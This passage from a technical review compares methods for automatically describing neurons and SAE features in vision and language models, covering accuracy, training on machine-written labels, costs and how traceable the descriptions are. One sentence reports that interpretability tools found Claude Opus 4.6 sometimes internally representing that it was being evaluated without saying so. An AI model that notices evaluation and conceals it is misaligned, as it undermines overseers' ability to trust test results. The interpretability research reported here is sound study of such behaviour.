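Some examples suggest that the explainer gets information from the vector. For a feature that always fires most strongly on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's description is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer produced "forever". When the researchers injected a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, SAEVerbalizer produced "love of coffee". However, the researchers selected these examples and do not report how often such combinations work.

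### Does a model explain itself best?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* argues that a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning that a model trained to explain itself does better than a different model trained to explain the first, even if the other model is more capable. To test this, the researchers trained five models to describe the SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested the explainers on whole activation vectors from ordinary text, which none of the explainers had trained on.

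The other models may not use the same directions for the same concepts, so the researchers passed each vector to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B through a projection, a matrix that converts it into the receiving model's space. They tried two projections for Llama-3.1-70B. One started with random numbers, so the model had to learn the conversion from the labels. The researchers fitted the other beforehand on ordinary text, to convert the small model's activations into the large model's activations on the same words.

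The second column shows how strongly each model's activations along the SAE's directions correlate with the target's on the same texts.

| Trained explainer | Similarity to the target network | Similarity to labels | Correlation, SAE features | Correlation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | – | 76.2 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 77.0 | 0.446 | 0.493 |
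| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% | 77.1 | 0.427 | 0.469 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projection | 54% | 74.1 | 0.452 | 0.338 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | – | 63.9 | 0.395 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 70.3 | 0.406 | 0.211 |

The small Llama beats Qwen on every measure in the table and the much larger Llama on most, which fits the claim, but self-knowledge does not seem to be the reason. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, explains Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explains itself. If self-knowledge were responsible, Llama-3-8B should do worse.

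Fitting the projection in advance raised the large model's similarity score by 10 points and brought its correlation for SAE features level with the small model's. The large model's poor results with a random projection may therefore reflect the conversion more than its ability to explain. Each layer's projection for this model has about 34 million entries, and training on labels is an indirect way to learn them. Qwen also had to start from a random projection, and the researchers don't report a fitted one for it.

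Results for a second target, Gemma-2-9B, also fit badly with the idea that a model explains itself best. Its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 for similarity to the labels, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5, compared with 24.1 when unmodified. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5.

The researchers report that explainers do better the more their activations resemble the target's. This seems to be the better explanation of the results for feature descriptions. A model can most easily read vectors in its own format, and the target's close relatives share the target's format. This would also explain why training a model to explain itself takes less data. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, less than 1 per cent of the total, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final similarity score and Qwen reached 35 per cent.

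Another experiment, which did not involve describing features, gives stronger evidence of self-knowledge. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how the target's answer would change without the hint. The input was plain text, so differences in vector format could not affect the results. Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for Llama's predictions about Qwen. When the target was Llama, Llama was right 64 per cent of the time and Qwen 57 per cent. A copy of the target can partly do this task by answering the question again without the hint.

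### An adapter for another model

If the main obstacle is the format of the vectors, a good converter should let one explainer describe features from several models. Meng and colleagues tried this by applying their 27-billion-parameter explainer to the SAE features of the two smaller Gemma models.

They ran ordinary web text through a small model and the large one and recorded both models' vectors at every token. They then fitted an adapter, A(x) = Wx + b, to turn the small model's vectors into the large model's. A feature is a direction, a change in the vector, so what matters is how the adapter's output changes when the feature is added to some vector h:

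A(h + v) − A(h) = W(h + v) + b − Wh − b = Wv

The constant b cancels out, and the large explainer receives Wv. The method needs no labels for the small model's features, though the researchers used 200 labelled features to decide when to stop training the adapter. Both models must split text into the same tokens.

| Features from | Explainer | Ordinary filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, start of list |
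|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Itself, trained | 17.6% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B, through the adapter | 18.2% | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself, trained | 37.6% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B, through the adapter | 32.8% | 32.1% | 49.0% |

A larger model explained the 1-billion-parameter model at least as well as that model explained itself, which does not fit well with a general rule that self-explanation works best. The differences are small, and each result comes from a single training run. The larger explainer also trained on 48,000 labels, while the small ones trained on 24,000 each. The test features in the last column are the same 200 used to decide when to stop training the adapter, so that column overstates the adapter's performance. With the 4-billion-parameter model, self-explanation was clearly better.

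An explainer transfers more easily to a different SAE on the same layer of the same model, because the vectors are already in the right format. Without further training or an adapter, the 27-billion-parameter explainer's descriptions agreed with 64 per cent of the labels for a smaller SAE's features under the ordinary filter, compared with 52 per cent for the SAE it was trained on.

### Inherited mistakes

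One objection to training an explainer on machine-written labels is that it will reproduce their mistakes, and many of the labels are bad. Before training, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features of one Gemma SAE by hand. For 155 of them, the exemplars had no coherent pattern. The Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 of the remaining 45, so only 11.5 per cent of the 200 features had both a clear pattern and a correct label.

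Bad labels also make the tests less reliable. An explainer that has learned a common mistake gets full marks when the reference label contains the same mistake, and a good description can score badly because the label is wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the researchers examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero for similarity to the label. They blamed poor labels for about 44 per cent of the cases and the judge for 11 per cent. In another 18 per cent, the feature fired too rarely to characterise. About 27 per cent were clear mistakes by the explainer.

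Meng and colleagues responded by filtering the labels. A language model checked each one against up to 12 exemplars, and they trained only on labels that fitted a consistent pattern. They looked at 50 of the remaining pairs and found them generally sound, but still warn that their explainer may inherit errors. Filtering also removes features without a clear pattern, so the explainer has no examples from which to learn that some features have no good description. It will presumably label those features confidently too.

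A model doesn't have to learn every mistake in its training data, though. If a label's error is unrelated to the feature's vector, the model can't predict that error for new features, so it learns something closer to the right answer. For example, one Llama feature fires on phrases like "rather than". Its label on Neuronpedia is "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained explainer's description was much better: "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". Cases like this can explain how the explainer outscored the labels it was trained on.

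However, if prompted models consistently describe features too broadly, or ignore weak activations because their prompts show only the strongest exemplars, an explainer trained on their descriptions can learn to do the same. Correcting such a habit requires information from outside the labels, such as the target network's real activations. Choi et al. used activations to pick the best of 50 descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini, and training GPT-4o-mini on descriptions picked this way made it a better explainer. He et al. used activations more directly.

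### Rewarding descriptions that activate the feature

SAEExplainer's training has two stages. In the first, He and colleagues fine-tune a Llama or Gemma model on Neuronpedia labels for 10,000 to 40,000 features, depending on the target network. The model learns the format and the basic skill from these labels, but it also learns any errors in them.

In the second stage, the explainer writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand new features. Another language model writes four short texts based on each candidate, and the target network processes them. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. A fluent but inaccurate description typically scores zero, because none of its texts activate the feature.

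The researchers use the highest-scoring candidate as the preferred description, and the best candidate that scores at least 15 per cent lower as the rejected one. If the six candidates score 40, 37, 30, 12, 0 and 0, the preferred description is the one with 40 and the rejected one must score 34 or less, which makes it the one with 30. The explainer therefore has to learn to tell a good description from a fairly good one, which is harder than telling a good one from nonsense.

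The explainer then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β [ log (p(w) / p₀(w)) − log (p(l) / p₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred description and l the rejected one, p is the probability the explainer now assigns to a description, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before this round. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a small constant, 0.1 in the first round. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred description and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. The procedure runs twice, and in the second round the improved explainer writes the candidates.

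One feature in Llama shows the effect. After the first stage, the explainer described it as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from that description activated it strongly. After one preference round, the description was about shipbuilding and the fates of ships, and 80 per cent of the texts activated it strongly. After the second round, the description mentioned the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all of the texts activated it strongly.

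### Against GPT-5 and Claude

He et al. compared SAEExplainer's descriptions with those that three general-purpose models had written for Neuronpedia after reading exemplars. The main measure, generative accuracy, resembles CoSy's test for vision networks. A language model writes ten sentences from a description, and the score is the percentage of sentences that activate the feature above half its highest recorded activation. The table covers 300 unseen SAE features per layer.

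| Target network and layer | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

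The first column matters most for the objection about inherited mistakes, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels that SAEExplainer trained on. SAEExplainer beat GPT-4o-mini on every layer, by 10 to 27 points. Training on the labels alone didn't produce this lead. On layer 15 of Llama, the version trained only on labels did worst of the three training stages. The first preference round then raised the pass rate on a simpler test by 20 points. A description passes this test if texts written to fit it activate the feature more than unrelated texts do.

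SAEExplainer also beat GPT-5 and Claude on every layer, though sometimes narrowly. On layer 15 of Llama, its lead over GPT-5 was statistically significant (p = 0.001). He et al. report no such test against Claude, which was only 2.7 points behind. On the simpler test with unrelated texts, SAEExplainer came first on five of the six layers, and GPT-5 and Claude both beat it by 2 points on the sixth.

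Another test checked whether descriptions matched a feature's effect on the output. The researchers strengthened the feature while the target network wrote text, did the same with each of two random features, and had a judge pick the text that matched the description. Guessing would be correct 33 per cent of the time. SAEExplainer again led on five of six layers, with 68 to 77 per cent correct. On the sixth, layer 22 of the largest Gemma, no method got more than 40 per cent.

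The general-purpose models wrote their descriptions from exemplars and got no feedback on whether the descriptions worked, while SAEExplainer had learned from activation scores for thousands of features. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of training from the value of feedback. A fairer comparison would give GPT-5 six attempts per feature and keep the description whose texts activated the feature most. In the experiments with prompted models, this sort of feedback improved descriptions without changing the explainer's weights.

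### Dart and "Hates"

He and colleagues present two cases in detail. The first is a feature in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, which Neuronpedia describes as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence written from this label, about a button on a web page, didn't activate the feature. SAEExplainer's description names the programming language Dart and specific parts of it, such as the "dart:core" library. A sentence written from that description produced an activation of 135.5, above the highest on record, 80.6.

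The second is a feature in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5 described it as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a sentence about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report did not activate it. SAEExplainer described it as responding to film titles that contain the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a previous maximum of 3.0.

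He and colleagues call GPT-5's description a hallucination, but "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s". The description is far too broad, as is the Neuronpedia label in the Dart case. SAEExplainer's descriptions are much more useful because they name something that does activate the feature, though they may include details that don't matter. Every "Hates" in the test sentence was part of a film title, so the sentence can't show whether the feature activates on the word alone or only when it is in a title. "My brother hates Mondays" would have been a better test.

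The reward does little to discourage such details. It depends on the highest activation produced by four texts written from the description, so a description can score well by naming the strongest triggers, and leaving out weaker ones doesn't reduce the reward. For the dogs-in-snow neuron, "huskies in snow" would earn the full reward. The researchers saw signs of this when they varied the number of candidates per feature from two to ten. With more candidates, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions matched the feature's effect on the output less well. They conclude that optimising for the highest activation sacrifices some breadth of meaning. Generative accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because it is also measured only on texts written from the description.

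A small test with people avoids this circularity. Three annotators read a description and two existing texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one on a similar subject that didn't, and picked the one they thought activated it. On average, they were right for 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31.0 with the default Neuronpedia labels. Guessing would give 25. A description that named only a few of a feature's triggers would have failed whenever the activating text contained a different one, so SAEExplainer's descriptions can't be drastically too narrow. But the test used only strongly activating texts, so it doesn't show how well the descriptions cover weaker activations.

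## What each approach costs

Describing neurons can involve collecting human annotations, training an explainer, gathering exemplars, writing the descriptions and checking them. Annotation and training happen only once. Exemplars have to be gathered again for every new target network, and descriptions have to be written and checked for every neuron.

| Method | Once | Per target network | Per neuron or feature |
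|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Pixel labels | Running the labelled images | Comparing masks with every label |
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP's scores for pictures and words | Recording activations | A short calculation |
| MILAN | Human descriptions, training | Finding exemplars | One run of a small captioner |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Nothing | Finding exemplars | Captions, summaries, 50 generated pictures |
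| MAIA | Nothing | Finding exemplars | Several rounds of experiments |
| Prompted language model | Nothing | Finding exemplars | Reading exemplars, writing |
| Transluce's explainer | Machine-written examples, training | Finding exemplars | 50 attempts, each scored |
| SAEVerbalizer | Machine-written labels, training | Nothing for a new SAE on the same layer | One short prompt |

### Running times

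In 2022, Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods on the same graphics processor (GPU), a Tesla P100, as each described all 3,904 neurons in five layers of ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues later reported 38.8 seconds per neuron for Describe-and-Dissect on a different GPU, a Tesla V100. At that rate, the same job would take about 42 hours.

| Method | Time for five layers | Seconds per neuron |
|---|---|---|
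| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s | 0.06 |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s | 0.85 |
| Network Dissection | Over 4 hours | Over 3.7 |
| Compositional Explanations | Well over 14 hours | Over 13 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (V100) | About 42 hours | 38.8 |

MILAN's 55 minutes excludes annotation and training. The 60,000 human descriptions cost $4,800. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that each took 30 seconds, which comes to about 500 hours of work. Training probably added little, because only two small recurrent networks are trained. Network Dissection's time also excludes labelling the pixels.

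CLIP-Dissect is fast because each neuron needs only simple arithmetic once CLIP has scored the pictures and words. Describe-and-Dissect is slower because it has to write captions and generate pictures for every neuron. Bai and colleagues had not optimised it for speed and suggest using several GPUs, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total GPU time. Users can also skip generating pictures, with a small loss in quality.

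### Prices per description

MAIA is much more expensive. In their 2025 preprint, Oikarinen and colleagues put the cost at about $65 for 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for 100 neurons in a vision transformer. These figures include repeat runs for neurons that got no description the first time.

The researchers had already replaced GPT-4V with the cheaper GPT-4o. They also tried three open vision-language models, which would have avoided OpenAI's charges, but these models failed to write working code, lost track of the pictures in long prompts and accepted only one picture at a time.

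Agents are expensive partly because the model has to reread the conversation in every round. If each round adds t tokens, n rounds require

t × n(n + 1) / 2

input tokens. With 1,000 tokens per round and 25 rounds, the limit in *AnyBottle*, the model reads 325,000 tokens, although the final conversation has only 25,000. Some providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the cost but not the number of tokens.

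Choi and colleagues give the most detailed cost figures for language models. Describing all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cost $15,951 in OpenAI charges, and scoring the candidate descriptions took 2,891 GPU-hours, which cost $5,174. The total is about 4.6 cents per neuron, not counting the cost of gathering exemplars or training the two models. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

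The last column below shows what it would cost to describe all 458,752 neurons of the 8-billion-parameter Llama at each price. The rows for MAIA and the human annotators only illustrate scale, because those prices come from vision networks.

| Source of descriptions | Date | Price each | 458,752 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA, transformer neurons | 2025 | $1.16 | $532,000 |
| MAIA, ResNet-50 neurons | 2025 | $0.65 | $298,000 |
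| Three human annotators (MILAN's data) | 2022 | $0.24 | $110,000 |
| Methods before EleutherAI's | 2024 estimate | $0.13 | $61,000 |
| Transluce's explainer | 2024 | $0.046 | $21,000 |
| EleutherAI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 estimate | $0.0057 | $2,600 |
| EleutherAI with Llama 3.1 | 2024 estimate | $0.0009 | $400 |

Training-free methods avoid the one-off costs of training an explainer, but they can still be expensive because they may need a large model to work out each neuron from scratch. MAIA, for example, needs no annotations, but using it to describe one neuron costs more than twice as much as paying three people to describe it.

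Transluce's trained explainer also costs about 50 times as much per neuron as EleutherAI's untrained pipeline with Llama 3.1. The difference comes from making 50 attempts per neuron, 25 for each sign, rather than from the training. Each attempt, including scoring, cost about 0.09 cents, almost exactly what EleutherAI expected to pay per feature.

Checking a description can be more expensive than writing it. Choi and colleagues trained their simulator partly because an untrained one needed a large model and a long prompt, which made it too slow to score every candidate description. Human checks are far more expensive, at 72 cents per description in the preprint by Oikarinen and colleagues.

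### When training pays for itself

Training pays off once the savings on individual descriptions add up to its fixed cost. The break-even number of descriptions is

N = F / (c_g − c_t)

where F is the fixed cost of training, c_g is the cost per description with a general model, and c_t is the cost with the trained explainer. The formula assumes that both produce equally good descriptions. If c_t is higher than c_g, training never pays for itself.

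For MILAN, F is at least the $4,800 paid for annotations. The paper doesn't include a price for running the captioner, but if a GPU costs $1.79 an hour, the rate implied by Choi and colleagues' bill, running it costs about 0.04 cents per neuron. Describe-and-Dissect costs about 1.9 cents per neuron, excluding OpenAI's charges for GPT-3.5.

| Alternative to MILAN | Saving per neuron | Break-even |
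|---|---|---|
| MAIA, at $1.16 | $1.16 | 4,100 neurons |
| MAIA, at $0.65 | $0.65 | 7,400 neurons |
| Describe-and-Dissect | About $0.019 | About 250,000 neurons |
| CLIP-Dissect | None | Never |

Compared with MAIA at 65 cents, MILAN would pay for itself after about two networks the size of ResNet-50. But MILAN's descriptions scored lower than MAIA's in the automatic screening, so part of the saving comes from accepting worse descriptions. CLIP-Dissect scored higher than both and costs less to run. Today's users don't have to pay the $4,800, because the annotations are public. Their only fixed cost is training a model, unless they need descriptions of a kind of network the annotations don't cover.

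Transluce's explainer allows a fairer comparison, between trained and untrained versions of GPT-4o-mini. The untrained version needs an estimated 150 attempts to match 50 by the trained one. The calculation below is for one set of exemplars, which covers either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron.

Based on the bill, writing one description with the trained model cost 0.070 cents and scoring it cost 0.023 cents. We assume the untrained model cost half as much per token, in line with OpenAI's 2024 list prices.

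| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, per attempt | 0.070 cents | 0.035 cents (assumed) |
| Scoring, per attempt | 0.023 cents | 0.023 cents |
| Attempts | 50 | 150 |
| Total per exemplar set | 4.6 cents | 8.6 cents |

Training therefore saves about 4 cents per exemplar set. Without the difference in token prices, it would save about 9 cents.

The fixed cost was low because a model wrote the training examples. Choi and colleagues used 50 attempts for each of 4,000 exemplar sets, which would cost about $115 at the untrained rate. Assuming fine-tuning cost another $35, the fixed cost F is $150 and the break-even point is 3,750 exemplar sets, or about 1,900 neurons. Both versions need the simulator, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison.

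Staff time could easily cost more than all of this. If it raised F to $10,000, the break-even point would be 125,000 neurons, about 27 per cent of those in this Llama model. Training would still be cheaper for a project that described the whole model, but not for one that studied a few layers.

### Falling model prices

Cheaper general models reduce the saving from training without lowering the cost of human annotations, so a trained explainer has to describe more neurons to break even. If MAIA's price fell from 65 cents to 6.5 cents, MILAN's break-even point would rise from 7,400 neurons to about 74,000.

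Falling prices have a different effect when models write the training data, as they did for Transluce's explainer. If all the prices in that example fell by 90 per cent, the $150 fixed cost would become $15 and the saving per exemplar set would fall from 4 cents to 0.4 cents, so the break-even point would stay at 3,750 exemplar sets. It would rise only if some of the fixed cost, such as salaries, didn't fall.

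EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline would cost about 1/150 as much as earlier methods. The savings come partly from cheaper models, but also from replacing simulation with scoring tests that need less compute and from leaving out step-by-step reasoning.

Users who always switch to the best available model may not save money. When Bai and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo in Describe-and-Dissect, it cost 20 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. EleutherAI estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 6.5 times as much as Llama 3.1, but its explanations scored only slightly higher.

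### Explainers that need no exemplars

Meng and colleagues point out that for every new SAE, exemplar-based methods must again process a large collection of texts, search for exemplars and summarize each feature. SAEVerbalizer needs only a feature's vector and a short fixed prompt.

The cost of running the texts depends on the size of the target network and the number of tokens:

GPU-seconds ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens / operations per second

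The estimates below assume that a GPU performs 125 trillion operations per second and again costs $1.79 an hour. They leave out the cost of storing and searching the activations.

| Target network | 10 million tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | $0.64 | $640 |
| 405 billion parameters | $32 | $32,000 |

EleutherAI used a sample of the smaller size. Running it through an 8-billion-parameter network costs almost nothing, but it misses rare features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that, in SAEs with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15 per cent of features never fired on the sample. About another 15 per cent fired at most 200 times. Finding exemplars for these features takes more text, so avoiding exemplars saves the most when the target network is large and many of its features are rare.

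It also doesn't have to process exemplars for each feature. In Choi and colleagues' project, GPT-4o-mini processed about 2,200 input tokens for every 26 it generated. It made 25 attempts per exemplar set, so it processed similar material repeatedly.

A trained explainer saves little money per feature, because prompting a general-purpose model is already cheap. If the labels and training for an explainer like SAEVerbalizer cost $1,000 and running it cost nothing, it would break even with EleutherAI's pipeline using Llama 3.1 after about 1.15 million features. That is more than four SAEs of the size that Meng and colleagues used (262,000 features each). Compared with the same pipeline using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would break even after about 176,000 features, less than one such SAE.

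Training an explainer saves the most for someone who trains many SAEs on the same layer, because one explainer can describe them all. Meng and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each layer they studied. Doing this for a whole network would multiply the fixed cost. The self-explaining Llama described features from 31 layers, so a separate explainer for each layer may not be necessary.

These savings apply only to writing the descriptions. Meng and colleagues warn against treating SAEVerbalizer's output as verified without independent checks, and testing a description against real activations still requires running texts through the target network. Anyone who checks every description would have to do much of the work that the explainer was meant to avoid. Checking a random sample would take less work, but would show only how reliable the descriptions are on average.

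## What a reader can understand, check and use

Explainers describe neurons in different forms. The examples below all describe the ResNet-50 neuron that fires strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. They are invented, but each is typical of its form.

| Form | Example | What a reader learns about dogs |
|---|---|---|
| One word | "Snow" | Nothing |
| Phrase | "People skiing down snowy slopes" | Nothing |
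| Weighted list | 2.0 × "ski slope" + 0.6 × "dog" | A dog activates the neuron about a third as strongly as a ski slope |
| Agent's report | "Fires on ski slopes, with or without skiers. Fires weakly on huskies and similar dogs, even indoors." | Which dogs matter, and that they need no snow |

Someone studying a single neuron will probably want the report. But Choi and colleagues described 458,752 neurons. At 250 words a minute, reading a 100-word report on each would take about 3,000 hours, and reading a five-word label on each would take about 150. People search large collections of descriptions instead of reading them, so an omission can matter more than extra length. A search for "dog" would find this neuron if its description were the weighted list or the report, but not if it were either of the other two.

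The numbers in a weighted list can look more precise than they are. Linear Explanations' predictions follow the real activations only loosely, so a weight of 0.6 for dogs is a rough guide at best.

When a neuron has several descriptions, as in the NeuronScope method of Liu and colleagues, the reader also needs to know which matter most. Tigges and colleagues address this by tracing which other neurons drive a neuron's activation and which use its output, then grouping activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that affected the network far more than the rest. "Colorado" is therefore a fair short description of the neuron that occasionally fires on "Tornado", as long as the reader is told about the exception.

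### Tracing a description to its source

A reader who doubts a description can look at whatever else the explainer produced along the way.

| Explainer | What the reader can inspect |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | A score for every word in the concept set |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions, five candidate descriptions, 50 generated pictures and the neuron's activation on each |
| MAIA | The programs it ran and their results |
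| MILAN | The 15 exemplars it started from |
| Transluce's explainer | The exemplars, and the rejected candidates with their scores |
| SAEVerbalizer | The feature's vector |

When CLIP-Dissect labels a stripe detector "zebra", the reader can look up the score for "striped" to see how close it came, and can see which pictures supported "zebra". They can't find out why CLIP gave those pictures their scores, which is a problem in cases like the heron neurons that CLIP-Dissect identified from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

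Describe-and-Dissect gives a reader more intermediate outputs to check. Bai and colleagues found that one description wrongly added that the animals were resting. If the captions mention animals lying down, the mistake began with the captioning model; otherwise, GPT-3.5 introduced it. The generated pictures show what the image generator produced for each candidate phrase, so a reader can discount a test whose pictures don't match the phrase.

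MILAN's captioner generates words directly from image features. Its attention weights might suggest which exemplars influenced the word "noodle", but they wouldn't explain why it described brass instruments as "noodle dishes". In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues warn that MILAN labels neurons using "another black-box learned model". They call its descriptions partial and potentially noisy, and say that MILAN should complement expert review, not replace it.

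This objection also applies to general-purpose models. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) complain that using a language model to explain another shifts the problem to "yet another black box LLM", whose answers depend on the prompt, any fine-tuning and the dataset. A prompted model that reads exemplars and returns one sentence provides no more record of how it reached its description than MILAN does. Transluce's trained explainer provides more, because its pipeline scores many candidate descriptions. How much a reader can trace therefore depends more on whether the method works in separate steps than on whether the explainer was trained for the task.

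Explainers that read vectors are the hardest to trace because they cite no examples. One example is the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or understandable text. Their explanations still became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the explanations indicated that the model sometimes internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods, which is sensible when an explanation gives readers nothing to follow up.

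### Doing without an explainer model

Golimblevskaia and colleagues try to describe features without a black box. Their method, WeightLens, works on the features of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate a whole layer of neurons. Only a few of these features are active at once. Each feature has one vector that determines what activates it and another that it adds to the target network's internal state.

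WeightLens compares the first vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and keeps those that match exceptionally well. It then adds tokens from the descriptions of earlier features that feed strongly into this one. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the network and discards any that don't activate the feature. The description lists the remaining tokens in their dictionary forms. A reader can trace every entry to particular weights and repeat the test that confirmed it.

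WeightLens produced a validated description for only 59 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 33 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the others respond to a token only in certain contexts, and a list of tokens can't specify the context. Exemplar-based descriptions of those features were also poor, so WeightLens mostly fails on features that are hard to describe anyway.

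Where the method works, its token lists were about as good as exemplar-based descriptions or better. They were clearer about what activates a feature, but worse at ruling out other inputs that also activate it. Readable summaries of the lists, written by GPT-4o-mini, scored comparably, so readers can have a more natural description without losing much accuracy, although the rewriting brings back a step they can't inspect.

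### Whether visible steps improve accuracy

There is little evidence that producing captions, pictures and scores makes a description more accurate, so their presence is a weak reason to trust it more. In Describe-and-Dissect, testing candidate descriptions on generated pictures raised the average rating only slightly. Methods with more visible steps also don't consistently do better. CLIP-Dissect, which has few such steps, did at least as well as Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA when people scored descriptions across the full range of activations.

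A visible record is more useful for finding mistakes than for avoiding them. For example, Describe-and-Dissect labelled some neurons "fishing", and their recorded activations would show whether they ever fire strongly enough for any label to be meaningful.

Bai and colleagues didn't test whether readers catch more errors when they have the captions and pictures. Researchers could test this by giving one group of people only the descriptions and another group the descriptions with their captions and pictures. Some of the descriptions would be wrong, and the researchers would count how many of those each group rejected. Readers might even catch fewer errors with the added material, since ten attractive pictures of "festive decorations" could make a wrong description more convincing.

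Anyone who can run the target network can test a description without knowing how it was produced. If SAEVerbalizer describes a feature as "forever", a user can try sentences with and without that word. The lack of a record of how the descriptions were produced matters more to someone who has only a published list of them.

### The neuron that adds "John"

Even an accurate, well-documented description can miss what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (layer 28, neuron 2760) that adds "John" to the output for both the password cracker and the Gospel author. Its description in Transluce's database doesn't mention the name.

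That description may still be correct, since it is only meant to cover what makes the neuron fire. But someone searching the database for neurons that produce "John" would miss this one. Someone who looked only at the inputs might also decide that the neuron is polysemantic, because password crackers and Gospels have little in common, even though the neuron contributes the same word to the output in both cases.

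A trained explainer wrote this description, but a general-purpose model given the same exemplars would have the same difficulty. An exemplar may include the word a neuron helps to predict, just after the point where the neuron fires, but the explainer would still have to guess whether the two were connected.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues give a similar example from Gemma-2-2B. One transcoder feature activates for words such as "on" and for certain verbs, which suggests that it represents grammar, but its main effect is to make the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

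### Describing the effect on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) proposes two ways to describe a neuron or feature by its effect on the model's output. Both produce a list of tokens, which an unmodified GPT-4o-mini turns into a description, so neither requires training an explainer.

VocabProj uses the fact that a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. At the end of the network, the model compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best become the most likely to come next. VocabProj makes the same comparison with the neuron's vector alone:

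w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the neuron's vector, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U contains the token vectors. The result, w, has one score per token. GPT-4o-mini receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

A neuron's effect on a token depends partly on the sign of its activation. If "John" has a score of −1.5 and the neuron's activation is −2, the neuron raises the score of "John" by 3, ignoring the rescaling. The real "John" neuron also adds "John" when its activation is negative, so a reader should expect to find "John" near the bottom of its VocabProj list, among the tokens that the neuron appears to suppress. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini both ends of the list, but for simplicity they don't distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it.

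TokenChange measures the effect directly by running 32 short, random pieces of text through the model, forcing the feature to a high activation, and listing the tokens whose scores change most on average. These changes include any effects the feature has through later layers.

The researchers tested descriptions in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and a description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. This test is lenient, since "names of US states" would probably pass for a Colorado neuron if one of the five sentences mentioned Colorado. In the output test, as in the one for SAEExplainer, a judge picked which of three texts matched the description, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

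The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. The output results are for SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, and the input results are for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Source of the description | Output test, Gemma features | Input test, Llama neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, unmodified GPT-4o-mini | 49.2% | 85.6% |
| Exemplars, Transluce's trained explainer | – | 89.8% |
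| VocabProj | 56.5% | 71.2% |
| TokenChange | 54.9% | 74.0% |

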